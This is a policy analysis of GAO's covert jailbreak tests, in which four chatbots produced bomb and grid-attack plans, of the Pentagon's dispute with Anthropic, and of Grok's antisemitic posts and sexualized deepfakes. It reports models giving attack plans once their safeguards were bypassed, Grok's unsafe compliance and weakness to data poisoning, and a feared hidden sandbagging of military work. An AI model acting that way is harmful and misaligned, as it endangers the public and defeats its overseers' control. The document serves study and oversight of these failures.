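The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does investigations for Congress, ran its own tests without telling the developers. It published the results on November 18, 2026, in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO-27-108814). Its investigators chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used AI platforms as of April 2026. They randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about a bomb attack meant to kill many people, and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid meant to damage the economy.

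Each platform produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. All four platforms' safeguards reacted, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. GAO did not publish its prompts or identify which platform produced each plan.

One company later went through more than 300 of GAO's prompts with the investigators. About a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals, and a third to attempts to steer the user toward something less harmful, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, said this was "almost showing off their safeguards", but that his team still got the information it wanted. His point is fair, because a high refusal rate offers little protection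 if an attacker can keep asking until he has a complete plan. The number of prompts still matters, because more prompts take more effort and give the company more chances to notice and ban him.

Checking a bomb plot is harder than checking an exploit, which a tester can run on a spare computer. GAO worked with experts to decide which parts of the plans it could safely check, then checked them through research, surveillance and interviews. The people it consulted included the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Walsh said the experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect.

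The investigators also visited some of the sites and found mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026, Associated Press) reported that one plan had roads in the wrong places and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the target. An attacker who visited the site would notice such errors. A mistake in handling explosives would be harder for a beginner to spot, and an expert who reads the instructions may fill in missing steps without realizing it. GAO's checks therefore show that the plans could work for a skilled attacker, but they are weaker evidence of what an untrained person could do with them.

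GAO acknowledged that the information "wasn't new", but said that the platforms had turned it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Its summary of the method describes no comparison group, such as a second team with a search engine and the same deadline. The time saving is plausible because language models are good at collecting and arranging scattered facts, but it is an estimate, and the main claim about added danger depends on it.

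GAO also tested each platform only once. Four successes in four attempts are enough to show that its investigators were not just lucky, because with less than a 47% chance each time, they would have succeeded in all four less than 5% of the time. But one test per platform can't show which company has the best safeguards, and Anthropic objected to the comparison between models. GAO also warned that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

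Amazon's researchers found a new technique, told only the developer and the government, and got work that weaker models would do for anyone. GAO's investigators, by contrast, used techniques that were already common and got plans for killing people. The GAO results would probably score higher on discoverability, and also on capability gain if the plans really save time. However, Anthropic's scale covers only hacking and gives little weight to help that is useful only to beginners. That makes some sense for cyberattacks, where the worst damage usually takes an expert. With bombs, the greater danger may be a beginner who can suddenly do what only a trained person could do before.

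### How the companies and Congress responded

Anthropic told GAO that it could not verify the findings, but it accepted that a persistent person who lies about his reasons can get dangerous material from a model. It said that it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any one of them can fail. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, said that it works to improve safety with each new model.

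All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. They may well be right, and Anthropic did release Fable 5 with a much wider safety margin in June, but only a new test could show whether the same techniques still work. GAO ran its tests in the spring, dated its report October 16 and released it a month later. Most developers will have released at least one new model by the time an audit like this comes out, so GAO could make its findings more useful by repeating the tests on current models shortly before it publishes.

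Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked GAO for the study. She is due to take over the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2027 and said that one of her first hearings would deal with AI risks. She said a terrorist could "in less than 12 hours walk away with a concrete playbook". That is less certain because GAO itself cautioned about users' experience, and the people who took less than 12 hours were professional investigators who had consulted experts.

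Some people with violent plans do ask AI models for help. ABC News noted that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada had used AI to plan mass shootings, and that Anthropic had disclosed a failed attempt by users in Yemen to build missiles with its model's help. A count of such cases would not show how many attackers would have managed without AI.

### Should a model have to be impossible to jailbreak?

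During the June talks, officials reportedly wanted Anthropic to build guardrails that nobody could bypass. Anthropic says this is "probably impossible" for any AI model. The company has an interest in saying so, but outside evidence supports the claim. GAO got past the safeguards of all four platforms it tried. In an earlier paper, GAO noted that researchers claimed to have bypassed a new system's safeguards one day after its release.

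Nobody could confirm that a model met a standard of resisting every attack, because no number of failed attacks can prove that the next one will fail. A developer could come close by blocking everything that looks remotely like security work, but then its model couldn't fix a bug. If every model fails the standard, officials have to choose which failures to act on. They could recall one company's product and leave a rival's equally flawed product alone, and neither company could use the standard to object.

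An alternative is to judge a model by the harm its jailbreaks add. A rough estimate multiplies the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage each success enables beyond what the attacker could have done without the model. Suppose 1,000 criminals each try once to jailbreak each of two models. Half the attempts on the first succeed, but they yield only information available in any library, so the 500 failures add almost no harm. Only one in 10,000 attempts on the second succeeds, but each success lets a criminal do an additional $1 billion of damage. On average, that adds $100 million of damage, so the second model is much more dangerous even though its safeguards fail far less often.

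Officials who demand an unbreakable model may be thinking of something like the second model. Estimates of added harm are uncertain, and an error could be catastrophic if the model can help someone start a pandemic or shut down a national grid. This is a good reason to be careful with the most dangerous abilities. But no known safeguard is perfect, and a better classifier would still leave some risk, so it is a reason to withhold those abilities from the public entirely or to give them only to people the developer has checked, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.

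For less extreme dangers, judging added harm is more practical, but someone has to measure it. The company did so in less than three weeks by rerunning the Amazon problems on weaker models. For attack plans like GAO's, investigators could give the same assignment to two groups of people without special training, one with a chatbot and the other with only a search engine and a library. Experts would then grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. If the plans written without a chatbot were nearly as good, Congress would have less reason to blame the chatbots. If they were much worse, the companies could no longer reply that the information was already public.

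## What can a government demand of an AI supplier? The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic because it thought the company's restrictions were too strict. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. About four months later, officials had the opposite concern when they forced Fable 5 off the market over a jailbreak.

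Everyone agrees that the Pentagon was free to buy from another supplier. But it also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. This is an official finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it can bar the supplier from contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

### How federal agencies buy frontier models

Agencies often get a frontier model through another company, such as a cloud provider or a contractor that builds the model into its own software. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, through such partners since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The 59-page ruling, by Judge Rita Lin, includes a detailed history of the dispute.

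The Pentagon started with pilot contracts. In July 2025 its AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million and made similar deals with Google, OpenAI and xAI.

GSA, the central purchasing agency, negotiates discounts for the whole government. In August 2025 it announced deals that let agencies pay $1 for a year of Claude or ChatGPT. In effect, these were free trials. An agency that builds its work around a model may find it expensive to switch later, so it has good reason to settle the terms of use at the start.

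A cloud product also needs a security authorization before it can handle government data. In June 2025 Claude received the highest authorization for unclassified information under FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud services. Anthropic also got a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. These checks mostly concern whether the company can keep data and secrets safe, and they don't settle what the customer may do with the model.

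The White House budget office sets the rules for most other federal AI purchases. Its April 2025 memorandum tells agencies to avoid depending on one supplier and to stop suppliers from training their models on nonpublic government data without permission. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, so it leaves out the Pentagon's most sensitive purchases.

In July 2025 Trump also signed an order against what he called "woke AI". It requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In December the budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts and to ask suppliers for documents such as their usage policies. A supplier that breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem may have to pay for removing its model.

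That order concerns a model's answers, such as whether it gets a historical fact right, while the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what soldiers and analysts could do with the model. In both cases, officials objected to a supplier's values shaping a product the government was paying for.

### How a usage policy becomes a contract term

Anthropic trains its models to refuse some requests, filters what they do, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov has only a weak version of the filters. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores.

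The usage policy becomes binding when the customer, or the contractor that supplies the model, signs an agreement that includes it. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Lin described this as "a purely contractual limit". If an officer had asked Claude to choose targets for an autonomous drone, Claude's training might have led it to refuse, but the usage policy could not have stopped it from answering, and Anthropic would not have seen the request. The company could have complained, sued or stopped doing business with the Pentagon if it had found out later.

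The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into the other kind of restriction in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to resolve the refusals, which did not require renegotiating any principle.

An "any lawful use" clause replaces the supplier's list of prohibited uses with the law, so the government can use a model in legal ways the supplier objects to. For example, American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. A person could study only a few of these files a day, but a model could combine them into profiles of millions of people. Anthropic argued that existing law was not written with this ability in mind.

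Autonomous weapons are a similar case. The Pentagon's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. An "any lawful use" clause would therefore give the Pentagon a large say in setting the limit.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two restrictions. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which is an engineering judgment. A developer may well know more than its customer about how its model fails, and the two sides could settle much of that question with tests. Anthropic's objection to surveillance rested more on a political judgment that the law was out of date. The Pentagon had a stronger reply to that, because voters elect lawmakers but not Anthropic's managers. But a company doesn't normally have to sell a service for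 every legal purpose.

### From negotiation to blacklist

The Pentagon asked for the change in fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

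The public argument was less polite than the emails. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

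The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the other that it was essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, saying his company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

Trump posted at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phaseout for departments such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

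Read literally, the order would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements. Amazon, which supplies both the Pentagon and Anthropic, would have had to choose between them. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed Hegseth to issue the order.

Agencies began removing Claude the same day. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with questions and doubts, and Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

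On March 2, Michael signed the memorandum that described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft.

### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Michael's four-page memorandum contained the government's whole explanation for the designation. He worried mainly that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought somebody had crossed one of its red lines. An army that relied on Claude to sort reports of incoming missiles could lose lives if the model stopped working, whatever the supplier's motives.

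He gave two reasons for suspecting that Anthropic might interfere. At a meeting in December, he said, the company's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction. An officer would understandably not want to call a company during a battle, though Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility.

The second reason was that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, and the contractor as Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and Michael did not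 identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

The technical evidence contradicted the memorandum. Anthropic's staff stated under oath that the company could not see, change or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon had installed it. An installed model also does not change by itself. To alter it, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before deciding whether to use it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary.

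Government lawyers then raised a different danger, that Anthropic might hide something in a future version, such as a tendency to perform badly in operations the company disliked, and that testers might miss it. At a hearing on July 30, the lawyers argued that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't inspect them as it would hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*, Associated Press).

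This worry is more reasonable. Testing can't rule out such a flaw, and a developer that wanted to hide one would know which situations testers were likely to try. But the same is true of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

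### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge it in a separate court for each. The older law, usually called section 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about foreign spies and saboteurs tampering with military computer systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that this act gives a company 60 days to challenge its exclusion and sends the case directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. On March 9, Anthropic filed one case there and another before Lin in California.

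| | Section 3252 | 2018 act (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | Any person |
| What the person might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | The same first two acts, "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Interim decision | March 26: Lin blocked the designation | April 8: the court left the designation in force |
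| Main ruling | August 27: Anthropic won | September 25: the Pentagon won, 2–1 |

The California case was broader because it also covered Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks an action until the court decides the case. She concluded that Anthropic could probably show that the government had punished it for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused section 3252. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and officials could still switch suppliers by lawful means.

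The D.C. Circuit took a different approach in a four-page order on April 8. It mainly weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*) against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during an armed conflict. The court refused to suspend the designation but agreed to hear the case quickly.

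Both decisions could apply at once. For the next few months, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems under the 2018 act, while the injunction protected Anthropic's business with other agencies and its unrelated business with defense contractors. The difference in scope also helps explain why the judges in Washington saw the financial harm as contained. They were considering only the narrower exclusion, while Lin was also considering the government-wide ban.

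### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin's final ruling on August 27 went further than the injunction. She concluded that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as sabotage and hacking. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued for them in meetings, and she did not see how this made it an adversary that might secretly damage a system. If being stubborn about a contract made a supplier an adversary, the limits Congress put on the power would mean little.

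The Pentagon had also skipped steps. The law requires the secretary to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical letters that discussed no alternatives. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. He dated it March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

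On free speech, Lin asked what had caused the punishment. The memorandum stated that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Trump had called it "radical left". Before the dispute became public, the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic for two years under the same restrictions without recording any supply chain concern.

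The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. It also argued that, as a customer, it could take a contractor's conduct into account. Courts give the government more freedom when it manages its contracts than when it regulates the public. But Lin pointed out that an ordinary customer doesn't forbid other companies to shop at the same store. By trying to forbid this, the government had acted as a regulator.

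She also cited the Pentagon's continued contract talks and the government's later interest in Anthropic's Mythos model, which the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using in April. Neither suggested that officials feared sabotage. This argument is persuasive against the claim that Anthropic was an enemy, but weaker against a milder concern, since an agency might use Mythos to look for software flaws and still not want to depend on its developer in combat.

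Lin rejected only one main claim, that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued against her decision. He agreed that the government cannot end a court's review by invoking "national security", but thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty that commanders face when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

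### How the Pentagon could say that the designation stood

On September 3, a week after Lin's ruling, the Pentagon told the D.C. Circuit that the ruling did not help Anthropic there. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) quoted the filing as calling the two designations "distinct agency actions". The Pentagon was correct, because Lin had set aside only the section 3252 designation. She had no power over the one under the 2018 act, since Congress had reserved those cases for the D.C. Circuit.

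On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the remaining designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252, but held that the 2018 act covers any person who might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use, whatever the person's motive.

The majority relied on ordinary dictionary meanings. It took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. On this reading, the evidence that Anthropic could not reach an installed model mattered less, because the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon,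 Katsas wrote, "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

The idea behind this definition is sensible, because a model that refuses to work in an emergency has the same consequences whether its developer is a spy or a pacifist. But the definition seems far too broad. Suppose a company sells the Pentagon mapping software with a license for 500 users, and the software blocks the 501st. The company would meet the definition, because it has controlled the product so as to decline to allow its use. The secretary would still have to conclude that excluding the company was necessary for national security.

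Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", show that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also found that the record of Congress's deliberations pointed to different threats from the one the majority described. Henderson's reading is more natural, since an openly negotiated license term does not fit well in a list that begins with sabotage and malicious code.

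### Where the courts really disagree

The different definitions explain why the courts could disagree about the statutes, but not why they disagreed about free speech. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's public advocacy, but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential. Lin had concluded that the same officials, acting in the same week, were punishing the company for criticizing them.

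The February 24 ultimatum partly supports the D.C. Circuit's view. Hegseth made the threat before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract, so Anthropic might have escaped the designation by signing. But if the contract had been the only concern, Michael would have had no reason to cite the company's behavior in the press when he explained why its risk had increased. The evidence suggests that both the refusal and the publicity mattered.

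The ultimatum also makes the supposed technical danger harder to believe. Signing would not have changed Claude or prevented Anthropic from secretly altering the next version, so if a signature was enough to satisfy Hegseth, he was probably more concerned about the terms than about sabotage. Government lawyers later implied that a signature would not have been enough, in which case the ultimatum wrongly presented signing as a way to resolve the dispute.

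The courts also disagreed about fair procedure. Anthropic learned the reasons for its designation only after it sued. Lin held that the company should have had a chance to answer beforehand, and cited an August ruling in which the D.C. Circuit required such notice before the Pentagon labeled Hesai a "Chinese military company". The panel in Anthropic's case accepted the Pentagon's claim of urgency. It added that any mistake was harmless because the department had sent its materials on March 19, considered Anthropic's response, and refused on June 3 to change its decision.

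That reasoning is open to doubt. An official who has publicly called a decision "final", as Hegseth had, may find it harder to change his mind than one who hears the objections first. The claim of urgency also fits poorly with the Pentagon's plan to keep using Claude during a six-month phaseout.

### The state of the appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

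In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Full courts rarely grant requests for rehearing, but the split vote and the conflict with Lin's ruling improve Anthropic's chances.

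In California, the government had appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Observers expected the government to challenge her August ruling as well.

For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's right to compete for business with other agencies, and contractors may use Claude for work unrelated to the military. Some may drop it anyway. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A small contractor could find that cheaper than proving it never used Claude for military work.

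### What the government now asks of every supplier

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from June 2026, turns Michael's worry into a general rule that no supplier may be able to switch off or change a system the military depends on. This rule addresses the danger more directly than a supply chain designation, because it applies to every supplier and concerns what a company can do, regardless of what officials think of its opinions.

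Whether a supplier can comply depends mainly on where the model runs. On the evidence before Lin, Claude Gov already met most of the requirement, because Anthropic could not reach the installed models. But a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own service. That same month Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone within hours, although it did so under a government order.

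The rule cannot make a supplier provide the next model. A military that refuses every update will soon have an outdated system, and one that accepts updates has to trust the developer or test its work thoroughly. Having several suppliers reduces the problem, because the department could move the work to another developer if one refused to continue. Michael said in May that the Pentagon would "never again" depend on a single model, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*.

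The administration's June ban on using advanced AI for unlawful surveillance does not give Anthropic what it wanted, because the company was worried about lawful surveillance. Civilian agencies may end up with softer terms than the Pentagon's, since GSA has dropped its "must not refuse" clause.

Anthropic's rivals accepted more of the Pentagon's terms. In February, xAI agreed to all lawful uses in classified systems. OpenAI announced its own deal hours after the government punished Anthropic. The part of the contract OpenAI published allows all lawful purposes but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added that the department would not intentionally use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

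OpenAI said it had secured much the same protections Anthropic wanted, and would enforce them partly through its own technical safeguards. Amodei told his staff these safeguards were "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor that had just replaced his company, but the published terms do differ from what Anthropic wanted. OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on existing law and policy, whereas Anthropic wanted a prohibition even on uses the law allowed. OpenAI replied that its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit later by changing its policy.

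The Pentagon's acceptance of any such terms suggests that it would tolerate some limits if they followed the law and the supplier did not claim the final say. But the next supplier to ask for more will have to negotiate with the D.C. Circuit's decision in mind. According to Bot Mutiny, Henderson warned in her dissent that any company replacing Anthropic would have to give the secretary what he wants or risk the same label.

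## Does a public safety failure cost a company government business? The case of Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted the Pentagon's terms in the same week that Anthropic refused them. By then xAI's chatbot Grok, which is built into Musk's social network X, had caused two international scandals, over antisemitic posts in July 2025 and over sexualized images of real people, including children, around the start of 2026. Regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations, while the US government continued to buy Grok.

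### The posts of July 2025

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The new text included an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (quoted in Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On July 8, Grok praised Hitler in public replies to X users and called itself "MechaHitler".

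xAI deleted the posts and for a while let Grok answer only with images, according to PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts* (2025). Late that Friday it apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior". It blamed an update containing outdated code, which had made Grok prone to echo X users' posts, even extremist ones (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).

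JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic violent content* reported that the update had been live for 16 hours. xAI said the underlying model was not at fault. The company removed the code, added safeguards and promised to publish its new system prompt.

That explanation matters to a government buyer. If the fault lay in Grok's instructions and in the code that fed it other people's posts, an agency could avoid the problem by using the same model with different instructions. But if the model itself was too easily manipulated, the same weakness might appear in other uses, such as when Grok read a document someone had tampered with.

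### The images of December and January

In late December 2025, X users found that they could reply to a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress her. xAI had no effective safeguard against such requests, so users did not need a jailbreak.

The French nonprofit AI Forensics analyzed more than 20,000 images that Grok generated between December 25 and January 1. It found that 53% showed people in underwear, bikinis or similarly revealing clothing, according to Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore*. That figure doesn't show how many of the people were real or had objected.

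In the most widely cited estimate, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog, put the total at three million sexualized images of women and children within days (LexisNexis, 2026). Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) gives the period as less than two weeks, which works out at more than 200,000 images a day. About 23,000 of the three million images showed children.

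*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 as a minimum count of child sexual abuse material. This is a little too definite, because the number is an estimate and the European Commission has said only that some of the content "may amount to" such material. The estimates also count images, and one victim may appear in many, so the number of people affected is unknown.

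X first put the responsibility on its users. In early January its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Musk complained that critics wanted an "excuse for censorship". He then limited the image tools to paying customers, which probably reduced the number of images but kept the feature available.

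By January 26, X had also introduced guardrails against undressing real people. It added them within weeks, so they were probably missing in December because of X's priorities rather than technical difficulty. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by the Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle.

### What the government bought

| Date | Decision | Terms |
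|---|---|---|
| July 14, 2025 | xAI announces a Pentagon contract | Up to $200 million |
| September 25, 2025 | GSA offers Grok to all federal agencies | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |
| February 2026 | The Pentagon agrees to use Grok in classified systems | All lawful uses |
| August 31, 2026 | Grok goes live on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform | Sensitive but unclassified work |

xAI announced the Pentagon contract six days after the Hitler posts, as Mathews (2025) noted in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*. It was one of that month's four similar awards, and the Pentagon had probably settled most of the details before July 8. The timing therefore doesn't show that officials had weighed the posts and decided to ignore them. It does show that the posts were not enough to make them stop.

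The posts seem to have influenced GSA. The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk's xAI a huge contract* cites a Wired report that the agency was close to a deal with xAI and backed out after the posts. In August GSA approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for federal use, but not Grok. FedScoop quoted GSA's official position that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination".

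Technology Magazine's *Revealed* points to Musk and Trump's falling-out in early June as another possible reason for the delay. But it also quotes a GSA employee who said that managers were still asking "Where are we on Grok?" in the week after the posts. If so, managers were still interested more than a month after the feud began, and the posts are the better explanation for the delay.

The White House then stepped in. In late August, Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing service, wrote to staff that "Grok/xAI needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH", according to Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved*, which summarizes Wired's reporting. The schedule lists products that agencies can buy on terms GSA has already negotiated.

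GSA announced its deal with xAI about a month later. GSA (2025) called the 18-month term its longest for an AI agreement so far, and quoted Musk thanking "President Trump and his administration". The deal left xAI less than two months behind its rivals. The delay lost it almost no revenue, because at 42 cents each, 100 agencies would have paid $42. But such deals serve as trials that can lead to full-price sales, so a long delay could have been costly.

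The second scandal had even less visible effect. In December 2025, Pentagon officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil. They kept to the plan for Grok in January, while the images were spreading, and in late February also agreed to use it in classified systems.

Grok reached GenAI.mil only on August 31, but the delay was probably not a penalty, because ChatGPT arrived on the same day. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that both models had cleared Impact Level 5, which lets them handle sensitive unclassified data. The platform is open to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors.

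By then the military was already using Grok in war. In a sworn statement in June, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said a government version had helped US forces fire "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours" in the campaign against Iran. The government submitted the statement to protect an xAI data center from a pollution lawsuit, according to *Pentagon AI chief*, a report for The Hill (Fields, 2026), so Stanley had a reason to make Grok sound indispensable. The quoted passage also doesn't show how much slower the strikes would have been with another model.

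### What the government's own experts had found

The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (February 27, 2026) is the most detailed account of the internal warnings. It relies largely on unnamed sources, and the documents it describes are not public.

In November 2024, before either scandal, the NSA carried out a classified review of several language models and concluded that Grok had security problems that others, including Claude, did not. Under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok because it thought xAI had weak guardrails, had done too little red-teaming, and made its training data hard to trace.

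GSA's testers were more favorable at first. Before the September 2025 deal, they examined Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the July failures and looked for their cause. An official told FedScoop that GSA's data office then decided Grok 4 could be used within the safety team's guidelines (*xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*).

By early 2026 a GSA team had sent senior officials a much more critical report. It found that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that without additional safeguards the model was too willing to do what people told it. According to Futurism's summary of the Journal's article, GSA also considered Grok sycophantic and easy to manipulate.

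The two findings may be compatible. A model can behave acceptably with careful instructions and filters and badly without them, and GSA may have approved Grok only for use with those safeguards. But the later report makes xAI's explanation of the July posts less reassuring. A bad update may well have triggered the posts, but a less compliant model might not have produced them.

People who had tested Grok for the government also told the Journal that it was unusually vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on. This weakness bears more directly on military work than the images do. For example, if an enemy slipped a few hundred false reports about a bridge into a collection the model uses, an analyst who asked about the bridge might get a confident, wrong answer.

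The team of Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, sent its superiors memos questioning whether Grok met government ethics standards. Johnson left in February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to the Journal's sources. Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) quotes the Journal's report that the warnings came before the decision on classified use.

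Some officials saw the same behavior as an advantage. They found Grok good at imitating an adversary in war games, where a model that often refuses would be of little use. But Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at a Washington think tank, told the Journal that he did not consider Grok and Claude "peers in performance".

### Letters and replies

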